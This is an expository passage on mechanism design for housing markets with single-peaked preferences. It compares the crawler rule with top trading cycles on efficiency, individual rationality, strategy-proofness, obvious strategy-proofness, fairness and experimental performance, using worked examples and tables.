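In the market where owner 1 ranks the houses 3, 2, 1 and owners 2 and 3 both rank them 1, 2, 3, the organiser first passes owner 1 because she prefers house 2 to her own. Owner 2 prefers his own house to house 3, so he may choose, and takes house 1. Owner 1 moves up to house 2. In the second round she prefers house 3, so the organiser passes her again and reaches owner 3, who takes house 2. Owner 1 moves up to house 3 and keeps it.

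| | Crawler | TTC |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 | house 3 (best) | house 3 (best) |
| Owner 2 | house 1 (best) | house 2 (second) |
| Owner 3 | house 2 (second) | house 1 (best) |

Bade's own example has seven owners and longer chains of moves. Owners 1, 3 and 5 want the largest house they can get, owner 2 wants to stay, and owners 4, 6 and 7 most want houses 6, 3 and 5, respectively.

| Round | Who leaves | Who moves up |
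|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owner 2 with house 2 | nobody |
| 2 | Owner 6 with house 3 | owner 3 to house 4, owner 4 to 5, owner 5 to 6 |
| 3 | Owner 7 with house 5 | owner 4 to house 6, owner 5 to 7 |
| 4 | Owner 4 with house 6 | nobody |
| 5 | Owner 5 with house 7 | nobody |
| 6 | Owner 3 with house 4 | nobody |
| 7 | Owner 1 with house 1 | nobody |

The organiser passes owner 1 six times, and she keeps her own house because nobody takes it. TTC would give the same houses to everyone except owners 3 and 4. Owner 3 would get house 6 instead of house 4, and owner 4 would get house 4 instead of house 6.

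Bade compares the procedure to how hermit crabs exchange shells. Crabs that find an empty shell too large for them wait beside it in order of size, each holding on to the next larger crab's shell. When a crab that fits the empty shell arrives, it moves in, the largest waiting crab takes its old shell, and each of the others moves into the next larger crab's old shell.

### Efficiency and individual rationality

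The crawler is efficient because each owner who leaves takes their favorite of the remaining houses, as in a queue. Unlike in a queue, the order in which people choose depends on the preferences they report.

Individual rationality holds because no round leaves an owner with a house she likes less than the one she had. She moves up only in a round in which the organiser has passed her, which means she prefers the next larger house to her current one. That larger house is still available, because the house removed in that round is no larger than her current one. When her turn comes to choose, she can keep her current house.

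The argument for efficiency does not use single-peakedness, but individual rationality depends on it. With single-peaked preferences, an owner who rejects the next larger house never chooses a house larger than her current one, so any other owners who move get larger houses. If her ranking fell and then rose again as houses got larger, she might choose a larger house and force other owners to move down. The crawler is also strategy-proof on this domain, in a strong enough form that participants can see for themselves that they cannot gain by misreporting their preferences.

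### Who gets a house that several people want?

Owners 2 and 3 both want house 1. Owner 3 gets it under TTC because owner 1 wants owner 3's house in return, but owner 2 gets it under the crawler because he lives nearer to house 1.

The second pattern holds in general. If two owners live on the same side of a house that both like best, the one farther away never gets it under the crawler. Suppose both would have to move down to reach it. While the house is available, the nearer owner doesn't want to move up, so the organiser stops at her before reaching the other. The same holds for two owners who would have to move up, because the outcome doesn't change if the organiser starts from the largest house instead.

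Priority for neighbours has a price. In the market with three owners, the crawler's outcome is outside the core because owners 1 and 3 could swap their own houses, and Ekici and Yenmez note that the rule violates pair rationality. One can reply that owner 1 would gain nothing from that swap. But this reply fails with four owners. Let owners 1 and 3 rank the houses 4 3 2 1, and owners 2 and 4 rank them 1 2 3 4:

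| | Ideal | Crawler | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 | house 4 | house 3 | house 4 |
| Owner 2 | house 1 | house 1 | house 2 |
| Owner 3 | house 4 | house 4 | house 3 |
| Owner 4 | house 1 | house 2 | house 1 |

If owners 1 and 4 swapped their own houses, both would get their favourite instead of their second choice. So the crawler can produce an allocation outside the core even under Shapley and Scarf's original definition, in which a group can object only if every member gains.

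Both allocations in the table are efficient, and each gives two owners their first choice and the other two their second. Choosing between them means deciding whether an owner's claim to a house should depend on what she can offer in exchange or on how close she lives to it.

Liu and Zeng (2025), in *Equity in Obviously Strategy-Proof Exchange*, turn the first of these ideas into an axiom. They set aside owners who like their own house best, and repeat this among those who remain until no such owners are left. A remaining owner is "acclaimed" if somebody else likes her house best. The axiom requires that she get a house she likes at least as much as the house owned by anyone who acclaims hers. TTC always satisfies this axiom. The crawler violates it in the market with three owners, where owner 1 acclaims house 3, but owner 3 gets house 2 and would have preferred house 1.

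Liu and Zeng trace the idea to Aristotle's view that awards should follow merit. This seems a good reason to prefer TTC when owners have paid for their houses or looked after them. The reason is weaker when an employer has handed out shifts or parking spaces more or less by chance, since the holder of a popular shift has done nothing to earn it.

### A description by swaps between neighbours

When an owner takes a smaller house and several others move up, we can break this long cycle into swaps between two owners. The departing owner swaps with the neighbour just below her, then with the next one down, until she reaches the house she wants. Every swap brings her nearer to her favourite, and each neighbour gains too, because the organiser passes only owners who want a larger house. *Swap Dynamics in Single-Peaked Housing Markets* uses this to show that mutually beneficial swaps can always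 reach the crawler's outcome.

This leads to a simpler description of the rule, without any walk along the line. Call two owners neighbours if no remaining house lies between theirs, and say that they face each other if the lower one wants to move up and the upper one wants to move down. Then repeat either of these moves, in any order, until nobody is left:

- an owner who is in her favourite remaining house leaves with it;
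- two neighbours who face each other swap houses.

One of the moves is always possible. If nobody is in their favourite house, the owner of the smallest house must want to move up and the owner of the largest must want to move down, so some owner who wants to move up must be next to one who wants to move down. The process must end because every swap makes both owners better off.

The result is always the crawler's allocation, because neither move changes what the crawler would do. For swaps, Tamura and Hosseini rely on a fact Tamura proved in earlier work. Suppose Carol lives just below Dan and they face each other. Owners below Carol may leave first, but this doesn't affect which houses Carol and Dan occupy or which directions they want to move. The organiser then passes Carol and stops at Dan, who takes Carol's house or a smaller one, and Carol moves up into Dan's. If they had swapped beforehand,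 the organiser would have stopped at Dan one house earlier, Dan would have taken the same house, and Carol would already have been in the house she now moves into. Everyone else would also be in the same position.

An early departure is harmless because the organiser never passes an owner who is in her favourite house. She therefore never moves, and her house never becomes available to anyone else.

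In the market with three owners, owners 1 and 2 face each other and swap, and owner 2 leaves with house 1. Owner 1, now in house 2, faces owner 3, and they swap too, completing the crawler's outcome.

### Starting from the other end

An organiser could also walk from the largest house to the smallest, asking each owner about the next smaller house and moving people down instead of up. Bade mentions this version as a separate rule. It would be natural to expect that it treats owners at the two ends differently, but Tamura and Hosseini prove that the two versions always select the same allocation. Their example has four owners:

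| | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Owner 1 | 4 3 2 1 |
| Owner 2 | 2 1 3 4 |
| Owner 3 | 1 2 3 4 |
| Owner 4 | 2 1 3 4 |

The two walks proceed as follows:

| Round | From the smallest house | From the largest house |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owner 2 keeps house 2 | Owner 2 keeps house 2 |
| 2 | Owner 3 takes house 1, and owner 1 moves up to house 3 | Owner 1 takes house 4, owner 4 moves down to house 3 and owner 3 to house 1 |
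| 3 | Owner 4 takes house 3, and owner 1 moves up to house 4 | Owner 3 keeps house 1 |
| 4 | Owner 1 keeps house 4 | Owner 4 keeps house 3 |

The owners leave in a different order, but each gets the same house. This is because walking down the line also amounts to a series of departures and swaps between neighbours who face each other, and the order of these moves doesn't affect the allocation.

A profile can be single-peaked with respect to several orders of the houses. Tamura and Hosseini prove in their second theorem that the crawler selects the same allocation under all of these orders, even though houses that are neighbours in one order may be far apart in another.

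To see why, let $a$ and $z$ be the lowest and highest houses that anyone likes best. Someone with peak $a$ ranks the houses from $a$ to $z$ in that order, and someone with peak $z$ ranks them in reverse. So of any three houses in this stretch, each of the outer two is ranked last by one of these people. In an order that fits, nobody ranks the middle of three houses last. The houses in the stretch therefore appear in the same sequence, or its reverse, in every order that fits, and no other house can come between $a$ and $z$.

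Everyone's favourite lies in the stretch, so either someone there is in their favourite house or two neighbours there face each other. At least one of the two moves is therefore always possible within the stretch. The move is the same under both orders and doesn't change the outcome under either. After each move we can find the new stretch and repeat the argument until nobody is left.

Neither the direction of the walk nor the choice among fitting orders therefore gives the organiser a way to favour anyone. (A third theorem links the crawler to the random priority lottery when the endowments themselves are random.)

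### What singles out the crawler?

The crawler is efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof, but so are TTC and other rules. In *Object reallocation problems under single-peaked preferences*, Tamura (2022) found two lists of properties that only the crawler satisfies in full on this domain. Both lists include individual rationality and adjacent-endowment-swapping invariance, which requires the outcome to stay the same if two neighbours who face each other swap endowments before the rule runs.

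One list adds only separability, which means that if an owner ends up with her own house, removing her and the house from the market would not change what the others receive. The proof follows the description by swaps. Individual rationality requires that an owner in her favourite house keep it, separability lets us remove her from the market, and invariance lets us carry out any swap between neighbours who face each other. These moves eventually give everyone a house, and the result is always the crawler's allocation. The list does not include efficiency or strategy-proofness, but it implies both.

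The other list replaces separability with strategy-proofness and non-bossiness. A rule is non-bossy if nobody can change what others receive without changing what she receives herself. Together, the two properties ensure that once an owner is certain to keep her house, the others' rankings of it don't affect the allocation. We can then ignore her and her house, as we could under separability.

TTC has every property on the two lists except the invariance. Suppose that in the market with three owners, owners 1 and 2 swap houses before TTC runs. Owner 2 then keeps house 1, and owners 1 and 3 trade, which gives the crawler's outcome. Owner 2 gains from the swap, owner 1 gets house 3 with or without it, and owner 3 loses despite having no part in it. Owner 2 therefore has a reason to approach owner 1 privately if an organiser uses TTC.

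The crawler prevents this kind of deal between neighbours, in which one does the other a favour, but not deals between owners who live farther apart. In the market with four owners, owners 1 and 4 would both get their favourite by swapping before the crawler runs. Fujinaka and Wakayama showed in 2018 that two owners can never both gain from a prior swap under TTC. So an organiser who worries about side deals has no clear reason to prefer the crawler to TTC.

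### If people misreport anyway

A strategy-proof rule gives nobody a reason to lie, but it doesn't ensure that everyone tells the truth. Kurashita therefore studies the crawler's Nash equilibria, which are profiles of reports, true or false, at which no single owner could gain by changing her own report.

In some equilibria nobody trades, even if everyone would like to move. If all owners report that they like their own house best, no owner can get a different house by changing only her own report, because the others will all keep theirs.

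Kurashita's example has two pairs of neighbours who want to swap:

| | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Owner 1 | 2 1 3 4 |
| Owner 2 | 1 2 3 4 |
| Owner 3 | 4 3 2 1 |
| Owner 4 | 3 4 2 1 |

Each pair may trade or not, independently of the other, so there are four equilibrium allocations. Everyone finds the allocation with both trades at least as good as the other three, and each of the others at least as good as no trade.

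The general theorem is that, for every profile of true preferences, the crawler's equilibrium allocations form a complete lattice. Kurashita proves that if each owner is given the better of the two houses she receives in any two equilibrium allocations, no two owners get the same house, and the result is also an equilibrium allocation. The same is true if each owner gets the worse of her two houses. The top of the lattice is the allocation that results when everyone tells the truth, and the bottom is the original endowment, so in any equilibrium with false reports, each owner does at least as well as by keeping her own house and no better than if everyone were truthful.

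TTC has no such guarantee, as Kurashita shows with three owners. Owners 1 and 2 rank the houses 3 2 1, and owner 3 ranks them 2 1 3. If everyone reports truthfully, owners 2 and 3 swap and owner 1 stays in house 1, her last choice. In another equilibrium, owners 1 and 3 swap. Owner 2 reports that he likes his own house best, owner 3 claims to want house 1, and owner 1 truthfully asks for house 3. Owner 2 would rather have house 3, but he can't stop the other two from trading. Owner 3 would rather have house 2, but she can't get it while owner 2 asks to keep it.

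Owner 1 prefers this equilibrium to the truthful outcome, and the other two prefer the truthful outcome. No allocation is at least as good for every owner as both of these outcomes, because owners 1 and 2 would both need house 3. The equilibrium allocations therefore don't form a lattice.

Under the crawler, the swap between owners 1 and 3 could not be an equilibrium. If owner 2 asked for house 3 while the others reported as before, owner 3 would take house 1, owner 1 would move to house 2 and owner 2 to house 3. Owner 2 can always claim house 3 before owner 1 because he lives nearer to it.

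The theorem makes misreporting less worrying, since no owner would gain by steering the group towards an equilibrium with false reports. It doesn't show that a group at the lowest equilibrium in the lattice would move to a higher one. In the example, owner 1 gains nothing by telling the truth as long as owner 2 insists on keeping his house.

### Ties

So far every ranking has been strict. If people may like some houses equally, we can break all ties by a fixed rule, such as putting the smaller house first, and then run the crawler. Bade shows that this preserves individual rationality and strategy-proofness, but that with three or more owners no fixed tie-breaking rule guarantees an efficient allocation.

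Her proof needs only one owner with ties. Suppose that owner 2 likes houses 1, 2 and 3 equally. The tie-breaking rule must put one of them first, and for each possibility there are preferences of owners 1 and 3 that make it the wrong choice:

| House put first for owner 2 | Owner 1 wants | Owner 3 wants | What the crawler does |
|---|---|---|---|
| house 1 | house 2 | house 1 | gives house 1 to owner 2, so owner 3 can't have it |
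| house 2 | house 2 | house 3 | leaves owner 2 in house 2, so owner 1 can't have it |
| house 3 | house 3 | house 2 | gives house 3 to owner 2, so owner 1 can't have it |

In each case, all three owners could have had a favourite house if owner 2 had taken the one nobody else wanted. But a fixed rule determines his choice before the organiser knows which house that is.

Bade's solution, the circle-crawler, delays departures. The organiser walks up the line as before and stops at the first owner who strictly prefers her current house to the next larger one, or at the owner in the largest house. This owner moves to the smallest of her favourite houses but doesn't leave yet, and the owners in between move up. The organiser keeps a record of who has occupied which house. When an arrangement repeats, every remaining owner the organiser has stopped at leaves with the house she is in. The others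 continue.

Suppose that owner 1 likes all three houses equally, owner 2 likes houses 1 and 2 equally and better than house 3, and owner 3 likes only house 1 best:

| Round | Organiser stops at | Moves | Owners now in houses 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owner 2 | owner 2 to house 1, owner 1 to house 2 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 2 | Owner 3 | owner 3 to house 1, owner 2 to house 2, owner 1 to house 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
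| 3 | Owner 3 | none | 3, 2, 1 |

The arrangement has now repeated, so owners 2 and 3 leave with houses 2 and 1, and owner 1 gets house 3. Everyone now has a favourite house. If a fixed rule had put the smaller house first for everyone, the ordinary crawler would have let owner 1 leave with house 1 in the first round, and owner 3 would have had to stay in house 3. Here owners 1 and 2 stayed in the market and could make way for owner 3 without being worse off.

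Bade proves that the circle-crawler is efficient and individually rational, and that it keeps the crawler's strong incentive property. When there are no ties, the two rules select the same allocation. The circle-crawler typically takes many more rounds, because owners may have to pass through several houses they like equally before they can leave.

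## Can truthful behaviour be made obviously safe?

Owners never gain by lying under top trading cycles (TTC) or the crawler, but they may not realise it. Roth's proof for TTC follows chains of pointing agents through several rounds, and few owners could reconstruct it. Those who can't may try to outwit the rule, or may distrust an organiser who tells them that honesty is best. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) introduced a stricter requirement, obvious strategy-proofness, under which participants can check for themselves that honesty is safe. If every ranking is allowed and there are three or more owners, no efficient and individually rational rule meets this requirement, but the crawler meets it when preferences are single-peaked.

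### Two auctions

Li explains the idea by comparing two ways to sell a single item. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one private bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In a clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains, and that bidder buys the item at the price where the clock stopped.

Suppose the item is worth $10 to a bidder. Her best sealed bid is $10, and her best plan in the clock auction is to stay until the price reaches $10. The two auctions offer the same strategic choices, yet laboratory subjects are substantially more likely to choose the best strategy in the clock auction.

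In the clock auction, the bidder, who values the object at $10, can see that truthful bidding is safe without thinking about her rivals. If she quits at $6, she gets nothing. If she stays and plans to quit at $10, she gets nothing at worst. Above $10, quitting is at least as good as staying, because staying can only lead to nothing or a loss.

With sealed bids, a similar comparison misleads her. A bid of $11 might win the item for $5, while a bid of $10 might lose. To see that $11 is no better, she has to hold the other bids fixed and notice that whenever a bid of $11 wins at $5, a bid of $10 does too. Economists call this contingent reasoning, and people find it hard.

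### The formal condition

Suppose that agent $i$ compares her truthful strategy $s$ with another strategy $s'$. She looks at the first point in the procedure at which the two tell her to make different choices. Let $t$ describe everything she doesn't know at that point, including how the others will behave later and any earlier choices of theirs that she could not observe. Let $x(s,t)$ be the object she finally receives. Ordinary dominance requires

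$$x(s,t)\; R_i\; x(s',t) \quad \text{for every } t,$$

where $R_i$ means "at least as good in agent $i$'s true ranking". Obvious dominance requires

$$x(s,t)\; R_i\; x(s',t') \quad \text{for every } t \text{ and every } t'.$$

The second condition requires the worst outcome of truthful play to be at least as good as the best outcome of deviating, whatever the others do in each case. A procedure is obviously strategy-proof if this holds for every agent, every permitted ranking and every deviation. Since $t$ and $t'$ may be the same, every obviously strategy-proof procedure is also strategy-proof.

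The condition applies to procedures, so one procedure for carrying out a rule may satisfy it while another fails. Economists call a rule obviously strategy-proof if at least one procedure that carries it out satisfies the condition.

Li proved two theorems about obvious strategy-proofness. In the first, an agent knows which outcomes can follow each of her choices but can't work out which circumstances lead to which outcome. She can recognise a strategy as dominant exactly when it is obviously dominant. In the second, an organiser can make only promises that each participant can verify from what she herself observes. Such an organiser can carry out exactly the obviously strategy-proof rules. The condition is therefore useful both when participants find a rule hard to follow and when they suspect the organiser of cheating.

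### Why top trading cycles fails

Li proved that TTC has no obviously strategy-proof procedure on the unrestricted domain if there are three or more agents. A small example is enough to show why. Suppose that each of three owners likes her own house least, which leaves two possible rankings for each:

| | Possible rankings, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Owner 1 | 2 3 1 or 3 2 1 |
| Owner 2 | 1 3 2 or 3 1 2 |
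| Owner 3 | 1 2 3 or 2 1 3 |

In any procedure, some owner must be the first to make a choice that depends on her ranking. Suppose it is owner 1, whose true ranking is 2 3 1. If she acts truthfully, owners 2 and 3 may want each other's houses, which leaves her with house 1, her last choice. If she acts as if her ranking were 3 2 1, owner 3 may want house 1, and she will get house 3, her second choice, so the best she can get by lying is better than the worst she can get by being truthful.

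Owner 1 could reassure herself through contingent reasoning, since she gets house 2 by being honest whenever owner 3 wants house 1, whichever house owner 2 wants. But obvious strategy-proofness requires that she can see honesty is safe without such reasoning.

The same problem arises for every owner, whichever of her two possible rankings she has, so nobody can safely make the first informative choice. TTC's outcome depends on the owners' rankings, so an organiser who learns nothing about them can't carry it out.

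Allowing more rankings doesn't help, because it gives the other owners more ways to behave, which can only make the worst outcome of honesty worse and the best outcome of lying better. The argument also covers larger markets, since any additional owners may like their own houses best and stay out of the trade.

TTC is the only efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof rule on the unrestricted domain, and every obviously strategy-proof rule is strategy-proof. Since TTC is not obviously strategy-proof with three or more owners, no efficient and individually rational rule on that domain is obviously strategy-proof in that case.

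Any two of the three properties are compatible. TTC is efficient and individually rational. Leaving each agent with their own object is individually rational and obviously strategy-proof, because nobody has a choice to make. A queue is efficient and obviously strategy-proof, because each agent takes the best object left.

Troyan (2019) shows in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Implementation of Top Trading Cycles* that TTC has an obviously strategy-proof procedure exactly when a condition called acyclicity holds. He considers this unlikely in most applications and suggests that it may be why organisers rarely use TTC.

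### Take a house or pass

Bade showed that the crawler has an obviously strategy-proof procedure on the single-peaked domain. The organiser starts with the occupant of the smallest remaining house, who may take any remaining house no larger than the one she is in or pass the choice to the occupant of the next larger house. The occupant of the largest house can't pass. When somebody takes a house, she leaves with it, the others move up as the crawler prescribes, and the organiser starts again.

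A truthful owner passes if she prefers the next larger remaining house to her current one. Otherwise she takes her favourite remaining house. The proof that this is safe has two cases.

**If she takes a house**, she doesn't prefer the next larger house to her current one, so with single-peaked preferences no larger house is better than her current one. Her favourite remaining house is therefore among those she may take, and she gets it immediately, so no other choice could lead to a better outcome.

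**She passes.** She prefers the next larger house to her current one, so her favourite remaining house is larger and all the smaller houses are worse than her current one. If she deviates, she must take her current house or a smaller one now, so she can't do better than her current house. If she is truthful, she can't do worse than it, because no round leaves her with a house she likes less than the one she had, which is also why the crawler is individually rational.

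If $c$ is her current house, the second case amounts to

$$\text{every outcome of honest play} \;\; R_i \;\; c \;\; R_i \;\; \text{every outcome of taking a house now.}$$

Neither case requires her to think about what the other owners want.

Bade's own proof says that an owner who passes ends up somewhere between her current house and her present favourite. This isn't quite right, since she can end up beyond that favourite if somebody else takes it. Suppose that the owners rank four houses as follows:

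| | Ranking, best to worst | Crawler's outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 | 2 3 1 4 | house 3 |
| Owner 2 | 4 3 2 1 | house 4 |
| Owner 3 | 2 1 3 4 | house 2 |
| Owner 4 | 1 2 3 4 | house 1 |

Owner 1 passes because she wants house 2, but owner 3 takes it. Owner 1 passes again because she prefers house 3 to house 1, and she moves to house 3 when owner 4 takes house 1. The theorem still holds because it requires only a guarantee that she never ends up with a house worse than her current one.

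The procedure depends on limiting what an owner may take. If owner 1 wanted house 3 and could take it immediately, she would have a reason not to pass, since passing might leave her in house 1. The limit also means the organiser doesn't have to check whether rankings are single-peaked, because nobody submits one.

The circle-crawler, Bade's version for preferences with ties, needs a further limit because owners who choose a house don't leave with it immediately. Suppose owner 1 passes and owner 2, who wants house 3, takes house 1 instead of passing honestly. If owners 1 and 3 then behaved as if they liked all houses equally, owner 2 could later move up to house 3, which they might not have got by passing. Bade therefore bars anyone who chooses a house from later receiving one larger than the house they were in when they chose.

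If owners submit complete rankings, the crawler is no longer obviously strategy-proof. Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura (2026), in *Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler*, give the example of house 1's owner, whose favourite is house 3. If she reports this honestly and everyone else wants to stay, she keeps house 1. If she claims to want house 2 most, and owner 2 wants house 1, she gets house 2. To see that lying can't help, she would have to compare the two reports for each set of reports the others might submit.

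### Top trading cycles on a line

Truthful behaviour under TTC can also be made obviously safe when preferences are single-peaked and there are only three owners. The earlier argument required owner 2 to rank house 2 last, which single-peakedness rules out. Bade's procedure asks owner 2 for his ranking first. If his favourite is house 1, an honest answer gets him house 1 or house 2, while a lie gets him house 2 or house 3. His ranking must be 1, 2, 3, so honesty is obviously safe. The same argument applies with houses 1 and 3 swapped if his favourite is house 3.

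If owner 2 wants house 1, the organiser asks owner 1 next. If she wants house 1 or house 2, she can have it. If she wants house 3, she gets house 3 or house 2 by telling the truth, and house 2 or house 1 by lying. If she does want house 3, the organiser then asks owner 3, who gets whichever house she names. The procedure is similar if owner 2 wants house 3. If he wants his own house, he keeps it, and the other two decide whether to swap.

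Obvious strategy-proofness doesn't guarantee that a rule's Nash equilibrium allocations form a lattice, as Kurashita's example of TTC with three owners shows.

With four or more owners, TTC has no obviously strategy-proof procedure on the single-peaked domain. Bade's proof considers profiles in which owners 1 and 2 want larger houses and owners 3 and 4 want smaller ones. Suppose that nobody has yet revealed more than this. The next table shows, for each owner, how the other three might trade without her, and how she might get the neighbouring house by asking for it:

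| Owner | Wishes of the others that leave her out | Wishes that get her the neighbouring house |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 | 2 wants 4, 4 wants 3, 3 wants 2 | she asks for 2, 2 wants 3, 3 wants 1 |
| Owner 2 | 1 wants 4, 4 wants 3, 3 wants 1 | she asks for 3, 3 wants 1, 1 wants 2 |
| Owner 3 | 4 wants 1, 1 wants 2, 2 wants 4 | she asks for 2, 2 wants 4, 4 wants 3 |
| Owner 4 | 3 wants 1, 1 wants 2, 2 wants 3 | she asks for 3, 3 wants 2, 2 wants 4 |

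Suppose the organiser asks one of them a question that would reveal more than her direction. At least one answer fits an owner who most wants the neighbouring house, but suppose her truthful answer is a different one. If she answers truthfully, the other three may trade among themselves and leave her with her own house. If she instead answers as though she most wanted the neighbouring house, she may get it, and she prefers it to her own because it lies in the direction she wants to move. Honesty is therefore not obviously safe for her.

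So nobody can safely reveal more than a direction, but the organiser needs more than that to carry out TTC. With three owners this problem doesn't arise, because once owner 2 says which way he wants to move, the organiser knows his whole ranking.

*Matching within Limited Distance* (Huang and Tian, 2024) gives a shorter version of the proof, in which each of the four owners has only two possible rankings. The paper extends the proof to larger markets by fixing everyone else's preferences.

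Single-dipped preferences again give a different result. Liu and Zeng report that Tamura proved TTC obviously strategy-proof on that domain. Only the owners of the two end houses can trade at each step, so the organiser can ask one of them whether she would rather keep her house or swap. She gets her own house if she asks to keep it, and if she asks to swap, the worst that can happen is that the other owner refuses and she still has her house.

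### Which other rules qualify?

Bade knew of three obviously strategy-proof rules for trade with single-peaked preferences: the crawler, the version of it that starts from the largest house, and TTC for three owners. She ended her paper by conjecturing that every other such rule is a combination of these. Tamura and Hosseini have since shown that the first two are the same rule.

Huang and Tian studied further rules between the crawler and TTC, called $r$-neighbourhood rules. An owner may point only to houses up to $r$ places away from her current one, counting only the houses that remain. Owners in a cycle trade, then continue from their new houses unless they already have their favourite. The result is always the crawler's allocation if $r$ is one, and the rule is TTC if $r$ is large enough to cover the whole line. All the rules in between are efficient, individually rational and safe from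 manipulation even by groups. But with four or more owners, the crawler is the only one that is obviously strategy-proof.

This doesn't make the crawler unique, because the size of the neighbourhood can also differ between owners. Huang and Tian give an example in which owners 1 and 4 may point to any house, while owners 2 and 3 may point only to neighbouring ones. If owners 1, 2 and 3 rank the houses 4 3 2 1 and owner 4 ranks them 1 2 3 4, the crawler gives house 1 to owner 4 and moves each of the others up by one house. Under the rule in the example, owners 1 and 4 swap houses and the other two keep theirs.

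This rule has an obviously strategy-proof procedure. The organiser first checks whether anybody wants to keep their house. If somebody does, only three owners are left to trade. Otherwise, she asks owners 2 and 3 which way they want to move. If both want larger houses, owner 4 can choose any of houses 1, 2 and 3 and is certain to get it. The other cases take more questions, but honesty is obviously safe in all of them.

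Bade didn't define what counts as a combination, so it is unclear whether this example refutes her conjecture. In *Obviously Strategy-proof Rules for Object Reallocation*, Tamura settled the underlying question of which rules are efficient, individually rational and obviously strategy-proof. He proved that they are exactly the "crawler-jumper rules", a family he defined by building on the idea behind the crawler. The family must therefore include Huang and Tian's example and TTC for three owners.

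An organiser can therefore choose among several such rules, and Liu and Zeng ask how fair these rules can be. Their axioms protect "acclaimed" owners, those whose house is the favourite of someone else still trading. The weakest axiom requires that if everyone else still trading likes the same owner's house best, that owner gets her own favourite among the houses being traded.

Liu and Zeng call a domain rich if it contains two exactly opposite rankings and if we can get from any object to any other in steps, where the two objects in each step can be someone's top two in either order. They prove that a rich domain has an efficient, individually rational and obviously strategy-proof rule that satisfies this weak axiom if and only if the domain is single-peaked.

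This result does not hold without the fairness axiom. If three owners may report every ranking except 3 1 2, the domain is not single-peaked, but the crawler is still efficient, individually rational and obviously strategy-proof. It violates the fairness axiom when owner 1 ranks the houses 3 2 1, owner 2 ranks them 1 2 3 and owner 3 ranks them 1 3 2. Owners 2 and 3 both want owner 1's house most, but the crawler gives owner 1 house 2 instead of house 3, her favourite.

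A stronger axiom requires that whenever exactly two owners are acclaimed, each gets their favourite among the houses being traded. TTC satisfies this axiom, but Liu and Zeng prove that no efficient, individually rational and obviously strategy-proof rule satisfies it on the single-peaked domain with four or more owners.

They propose a compromise called Designator, which works like the crawler except when someone takes a smaller house. In that case, the organiser looks for the acclaimed owner whose house that person wanted most at the start. If this owner is among those who would move up under the crawler, she goes directly to the newly vacant house. Then only the people in houses smaller than hers, down to the one that was taken, move up one place each.

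Suppose that owners 1 and 2 rank four houses 4 3 2 1, and owners 3 and 4 rank them 1 2 3 4. The acclaimed owners are 1 and 4:

| | Favourite | TTC | Crawler | Designator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 | house 4 | house 4 | house 3 | house 4 |
| Owner 2 | house 4 | house 3 | house 4 | house 3 |
| Owner 3 | house 1 | house 2 | house 1 | house 1 |
| Owner 4 | house 1 | house 1 | house 2 | house 2 |

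Under Designator, owner 3 takes house 1 first, and owner 1 moves directly to house 3. When owner 4 takes house 2, owner 1 moves on to house 4. One of the two acclaimed owners gets her favourite under this rule, while both do under TTC and neither does under the crawler.

A jump can temporarily take an owner to a house she likes less than the one she had. The rule remains obviously strategy-proof because she always ends up with something at least as good as every house she has held. But Designator treats the two ends of the line differently. When exactly two owners are acclaimed, the one with the smaller house always gets her favourite. In this example, starting from the largest house would favour owner 4 instead of owner 1. An organiser who uses Designator must decide which end to favour, a choice the crawler doesn't require.

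### Do people find the crawler easier?

People should make fewer mistakes in obviously strategy-proof procedures than in procedures that are only strategy-proof. Li tested this prediction with three pairs of procedures, each pair implementing the same rule in both forms. Subjects chose the dominant strategy significantly more often in the obviously strategy-proof form, even after playing each procedure five times with feedback.

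Chernulich and colleagues ran a similar experiment with TTC and the crawler at the University of Osaka. They assigned 200 students to four procedures, 50 to each. The students played 20 rounds in groups of five that changed every round. Each student started a round with one of five objects on a line and a single-peaked ranking that only she could see. At the end, the researchers drew one round and paid each student for the object she received in it, from 2,250 yen for her best object down to 250 yen for her worst, in steps of 500 yen.

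The procedures differed in both the rule and the way the students made their choices:

- In the two static procedures, students submitted a complete single-peaked ranking, and the experimenters applied TTC or the crawler to it.
- In the gradual TTC, everyone named an object at the same time, and students in a cycle traded and left. Anyone whose chosen object had gone then named the nearest remaining object on one side of it or the other.
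- In the gradual crawler, everyone chose at the same time whether to keep their object or ask for a neighbouring one. Neighbours who asked for each other's objects swapped. From then on, a student who needed to choose again could only stop or continue in the same direction.

Only the gradual crawler is obviously strategy-proof. Unlike Bade's procedure, it doesn't question people one at a time, so a person who is asked to choose learns nothing about what any particular other person has done. Chernulich and colleagues also prove that the organiser can run it while showing each person only the object she holds and the nearest remaining one in her direction. This is enough because preferences are single-peaked.

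The experimenters chose the 20 sets of preferences and endowments so that all four procedures would give the same allocation if everyone were truthful. The differences in the results therefore come from how the students behaved. To measure efficiency, they scored each object by its place in the recipient's true ranking, then divided the group's total score by what it would have been if everyone had been truthful.

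| | Efficiency | Truthful first choice | Truthful throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual crawler | 93.3% | 94.2% | 62.6% |
| Static TTC | 86.3% | 69.3% | 66.1% |
| Static crawler | 81.0% | 55.1% | 49.4% |
| Gradual TTC | 80.5% | 52.3% | 52.3% |

The gradual crawler had the highest efficiency. All four procedures performed about equally well in the first three rounds, but the gradual crawler was ahead in every round from the fourth on. It was also the only one whose efficiency rose significantly from the first half of the session to the second.

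The gradual crawler's efficiency lead over static TTC is less certain than its lead over the other two procedures. In tests that treat each group in each round as an independent observation, it is significantly more efficient than all three. But each procedure had only two sessions of 25 students, and students in the same session met repeatedly, so their results are not independent. When Chernulich and colleagues allow for this by clustering the results by session, the difference between the gradual crawler and static TTC is no longer statistically significant.

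The high rate of truthful first choices under the gradual crawler is partly due to an easier question. A first choice counted as truthful if the student moved in the right direction. She had three options, or two if she started at an end of the line, so guessing would have been right 40 per cent of the time on average. Under the gradual TTC she had to pick her favourite from five objects, and guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time. The result is still useful because an organiser may well want to ask easier questions, but the gap of 42 percentage points overstates the difference in how well students understood their incentives.

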